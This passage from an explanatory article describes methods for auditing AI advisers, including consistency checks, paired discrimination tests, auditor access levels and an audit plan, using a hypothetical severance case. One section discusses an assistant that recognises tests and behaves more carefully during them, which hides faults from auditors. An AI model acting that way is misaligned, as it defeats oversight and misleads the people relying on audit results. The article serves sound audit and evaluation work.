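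An auditor could apply this method to advice about severance offers. If signs of approaching retirement had an 80% share in determining whether the assistant told 1,000 varied employees to accept an offer, their savings, their health and their employers' finances would have little influence on its advice.

### The same client on two different days

Risk tolerance is also less certain than age or income, because people's answers to questions about it change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take. In 41% of the households where the same person answered both times, that person chose a different statement the second time.

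Bakshi and colleagues took 800 of these households and asked seven models what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They kept the household's 2007 facts and changed only the risk answer. On average, the recommended percentage moved by 10.5 points with the steadiest model and 16.3 with the least steady. Among households that had given a different answer the second time, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the changes came mostly from the risk answer rather than the models' randomness.

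Some movement is reasonable, since a new answer contains information. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much is reasonable with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, estimated from how closely the two sets of answers matched, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that other facts about the household predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 0.33. If a client's answer moves up the scale by one statement, the adviser should raise its estimate of her attitude by a third of a step.

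By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. This assumes, among other things, that people's real attitudes stayed the same between the interviews. Some probably changed, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between them. If the answers were much more reliable than they seem, with ρ at 0.8, advice from six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's would be close to the standard.

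Warning the models that the answer was unreliable raised the share of assets they advised clients who had refused all financial risk to hold in stocks from 4% to 22%, in effect overruling those clients. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, the client's answer differed by one step from her last one, and the adviser asked about the difference. When the client said that she had picked the wrong statement, the average effect on the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When she said that she had changed her mind, the advice still changed. However, the scripted replies were clear and the test supplied the question, so this approach would probably work less well in ordinary conversations.

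Maria's assistant made a similar mistake when it treated one remark about early retirement as a settled fact. An auditor could test how often the assistant asks a question like "Are you thinking of retiring early yourself?" before it relies on such a note.

### The same case from three different people

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited how models' mental health recommendations depend on who is asking. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, each in three versions: one in the voice of a clinician, one in that of a family caregiver and one in that of the patient. They followed each version with five questions, one open and four about particular kinds of treatment. They put every question to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 responses. Because experts often disagree about treatment, the researchers did not define correct answers.

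The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of responses to caregivers and patients and 66% of responses to clinicians. The gap was larger for lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. In response to the open question, the models recommended it to clinicians 92% of the time, to caregivers 36% and to patients 18%. When patients asked specifically about medication, the models recommended it 79% of the time. The models could therefore have told most patients about the drug but usually didn't unless they asked about medication, and a patient who reads a single answer has no way to notice the omission.

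The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, but the patient's version named it in only seven. Some of the difference between the answers may therefore reflect missing information rather than the asker's role. The audit also can't show which policy is right, since it might be sensible to leave a stimulant drug for a doctor to raise.

In a second part of the audit, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases. Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had itself rated below zero. The ratings were about the best first treatment, while many of the recommendations were for later use, so an auditor who counted treatment names without reading the conditions attached to them would have reported contradictions that were mostly not real. For example, the models gave two antipsychotic drugs slightly negative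 ratings for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of the 293 responses that mentioned them presented them as an addition after another treatment had only partly worked.

When asked about apps, the models recommended Headspace and Calm for all 19 cases. Either name would look harmless in a single conversation, but recommending both every time gives the two companies a very strong position. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether the pattern comes from deliberate marketing or from how often the apps appear in training data.

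An audit of severance advice could use the same design, with versions of the question from the employee, her husband and a personnel manager. If the assistant told only the manager that packages are often negotiable, employees would miss the most useful part of the advice.

### Whether the client can carry out the advice

Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, check whether a recommendation is possible and sensible to carry out before anyone asks how profitable it is. They score three things separately:

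- *validity*, the share of answers that break no rule about cash, fees or permitted investments
- *stability*, how similar the answers are when the same question is repeated
- *agreement*, how closely the answers match those of a fixed reference program

In one of their examples, a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, rounded up. A single order of $900 costs $2.50, but two orders of $450 cost $5. An adviser that splits the order this way pays twice as much in fees, even if it chooses exactly the same investments as the reference program.

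To show that agreement can mislead, Barbieri and colleagues built a test program that split orders in this way and ran it on 120 scenarios. Its agreement with the reference was 0.94, the highest of the five programs they compared, but only 58% of its answers were valid. An auditor who checked only for agreement with an expert would have ranked it first.

They also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 scenarios designed to be difficult. Without help, the two models gave valid answers 60% and 53% of the time. Explaining the rules in words made almost no difference (58% and 57%). When software calculated the fees and gave the models the results, 100% and 99% of their answers were valid. GPT-5.5's errors had all been in arithmetic, while Opus 4.8 had often failed to give any amounts.

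These results suggest that ordinary software should do an adviser's calculations whenever it can. An auditor of Maria's assistant could use the same kind of exact test to catch advice that has her drawing a pension before the scheme allows it, or a budget that spends the whole package without deducting tax. Advice that passed such tests would be possible to follow but could still be bad for Maria.

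### Consistency checks

Nobody has an answer key for most severance decisions, but an auditor can still look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general method. The auditor finds a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where the x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. If the questions stand in the relation P, the true answers must stand in the relation Q, even if nobody knows what they are. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

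For instance, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The table lists similar rules for Maria's case, with invented answers that break them.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A job is at least as likely to end within two years as within one | 35% within one year, 30% within two |
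| The chances of separate outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 100% | Finds work within a year, 50%; later, 30%; never, 35% |
| A better offer doesn't make accepting less attractive if nothing else changes | Accept for 12 months' pay, refuse for 15 |
| Opposite questions get opposite answers | "Yes" to "Should I accept?" and "yes" to "Should I turn it down?" |

Fluri and colleagues tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. The program scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.25 when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated the player's chance of winning at 68%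 and recommended a move, then lowered its estimate to zero after the player made that move. A deliberate search for such failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

Older language models broke simpler rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, and GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant a defendant bail when researchers added a crime to his record.

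More recent work extends these checks. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares a model's answer with its answer to a reworded version of the question, such as one with the multiple-choice options in reverse order. It also compares the answer with those from other companies' models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a broad category with the probabilities it assigns to the narrower categories within that category, and relates any mismatch to the model's accuracy and calibration.

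A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong. Passing is even weaker evidence, because an assistant that told everybody to accept every offer would satisfy several of the rules in the table. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so an auditor should also repeat each question before concluding that two answers really conflict. The rules must also be sound. "Older employees should be more likely to accept" would be a bad rule, because a 64-year-old may be only a year away from a full pension that she would lose by leaving.

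### Paired tests for discrimination

To test for discrimination, an auditor can submit pairs of cases that are identical except for sex, ethnicity or another characteristic that shouldn't affect the answer. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending matching job applications under different names.

Suppose an auditor writes 500 severance cases and gives each one to the assistant twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. In 440 pairs, both get the same advice. In 42 pairs only the woman hears "accept", and in 18 only the man does. The 440 matching pairs don't help to show which sex the assistant favours. If sex made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly, and a standard test measures how far they depart from that:

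(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576/60 = 9.6

Chance would produce a figure this large only about twice in 1,000 audits, so the auditor has good evidence that the assistant steers women towards leaving. But some of the 60 changes are not due to sex. The auditor should also give the assistant some cases twice, unchanged, to see how often its advice changes anyway.

*Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) tested models' assessments of how much investment risk people could accept. For each of 1,720 user profiles, it calculated a correct score from the relevant facts alone, so it could check whether a model's score was right and whether it changed with the user's sex or country. Barbieri and colleagues report that these irrelevant details did change the models' assessments. Fieberg and colleagues, however, found no evidence of discrimination by sex in the portfolios that their 32 models recommended. The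 two studies set different tasks, so both results could be right.

An audit that changes only the user's stated sex can miss discrimination that works through other facts. Suppose the assistant treats a career break as a sign that someone doesn't need to work. Its advice will push more women than men to leave, because more women take career breaks, but two prompts that differ only in stated sex will get the same answer. Flathers and colleagues also cite research in which a user's tone and grammar changed the treatment that models recommended. To detect such effects, an auditor has to compare the advice that real groups of users receive, then investigate whether any difference has a good reason.

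### Whether people who follow the advice fare better

All these tests examine the advice itself. To find out whether it helps people, researchers would have to track those who receive it. Comparing people who took an assistant's advice with people who ignored it wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. People who follow advice might be more organised, for example, or have more savings.

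A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers could recruit employees who have just received a severance offer and randomly assign each one either access to the assistant or an ordinary information leaflet. After two years, they would compare the groups' incomes, health and satisfaction, counting everyone in their assigned group whether or not they followed the advice.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 70% of people with the leaflet have enough to live on after two years, compared with 75% of people with the assistant. Researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assistant changed the decisions of only one person in five, the share with enough to live on would have to rise by 25 points among those people to produce the five-point difference, which is a lot to expect. Some people in the leaflet group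 would probably ask another assistant too, making the difference even harder to detect.

Simulating the results of advice is faster. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated people's lifetime finances if they followed the answers. Using real people's questions is better than using standard prompts because the advice depends on what people ask. But a simulation has to assume how markets and careers behave, and it can't show whether someone like Maria is glad she left.

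User satisfaction cannot replace outcomes as a measure of advice. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), 64 participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They preferred and trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality, although it gave worse advice.

Even a successful trial would show only that the assistant helps people on average. The assistant might still harm carers, or people with false notes in their records.

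### What the auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can't do their job properly if they can only send questions to a model and read its answers. The paper recommends giving auditors access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the developer trained and deployed it. The table shows how each kind of access could help auditors examine Maria's assistant.

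| Access | What it allows | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, through queries | Comparing answers to many invented cases | The assistant gives too much weight to age |
| The complete product, with memory | Reading, deleting and restoring stored notes | The memory software records a question about a sister as the user's own plan |
| The model's weights | Reading and changing activations | A concept that the written reasons never mention affects the answer |
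| Training data and development records | Tracing claims, and reading the instructions given to raters | Raters rewarded confident answers even when a decision was close |

An audit of a model can miss problems in the complete product. Flathers and colleagues sent each question directly to the model, with no memory or standing instructions, and they warn that users of the consumer products may see different answers. An audit like this might find nothing wrong with Maria's assistant, because the false note would never reach the model.

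An auditor with access to the weights and training data still couldn't fully explain an answer, but could check for influences that the assistant leaves out of its written reasons. Developers may worry that this access will lead to leaks, and users have a right to privacy. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for such access, and an auditor could limit the privacy problem by reading stored notes only with their owners' consent.

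Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested came in a fixed, dated version. Developers can update some of the others without notice, so an audit from March may not describe the assistant that Maria uses in June.

### When the adviser recognises a test

Audit questions often look nothing like ordinary ones. A real user seldom lists her age, income and debts in a table and asks for a single number. If a model has learned to recognise tests and is more careful during them, the results will be too favourable. Suppose the assistant relies on a false note in 10% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test conversations and never makes that mistake in those. The auditor will then see the mistake in only 2% of tests.

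A developer can produce the same effect by training a model to do well on a published test. Bakshi and colleagues recognised this risk, so they released a method for repeating their audit rather than a fixed set of test cases. They recommend that companies run the audit on their own returning clients.

If the assistant can tell it is being tested, that mainly makes good results less convincing. If it discriminates even when it has noticed a test, the auditor has little reason to think it behaves better with real users. To strengthen a good result, the auditor can use questions donated by real people, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and send them through ordinary accounts at ordinary times. An auditor with access to the model's weights could also look for activations that distinguish tests from real conversations, suppress them and see whether the advice changes.

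### An audit plan for Maria's adviser

An audit of the assistant's severance advice could combine these methods. It would have to cover the complete product, because Maria's problem began in the memory software.

| Test | What the auditor does | What would count as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Asks 400 users to check one stored note each | More false notes than the agreed limit |
| Influence | Varies the facts in 1,000 client records, and repeats real questions with doubtful notes removed | One fact decides nearly all the advice, or false notes often change it |
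| Repeated answers | Asks users about their plans and priorities twice, a month apart | A small change reverses the advice and the assistant doesn't ask about it |
| Rules | Checks probabilities, sums and deadlines | Answers contradict each other, or the user can't carry them out |
| Pairs | Changes sex or ethnicity and nothing else | The advice changes more than it does between identical cases |
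| Claims | Has employment specialists compare the assistant's claims with its sources, and compares its forecasts with later outcomes | Sources don't support the claims, or the forecasts are badly calibrated |
| Reasons | Compares the reasons the assistant gives with the effects measured in the other tests | It leaves out facts that changed the advice |

The auditor should choose the limits before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever it finds. The samples must be large enough to test those limits. If 4% of notes are false, checking 400 of them will usually give a figure between 2% and 6%. That range is narrow enough to show that the memory software has a problem, but too wide to show that an update has reduced the rate from 4% to 3%.

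Some of these tests are cheap enough to run after every update. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on queries for their main audit and its checks. User interviews and specialist reviews cost much more, so the auditor might repeat them yearly or after a major change to the memory software. An outcome trial could run alongside the other tests, but nobody should wait two years for its results to correct a clear fault.

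The developer shouldn't choose which results to publish. The auditor could publish a short report with the failure rates, the version tested and the kinds of access it had, and give a regulator the full records. It should also keep some of its test cases secret for the next audit.

Suppose the memory test shows that the software often records questions about relatives as the user's own plans. The developer could make the software record whose plan it is, and have the assistant confirm any old note before using it in a decision that is hard to undo. The developer could then search for users whose severance advice depended on such a note and ask them to check it, if possible before they reply to their employers.
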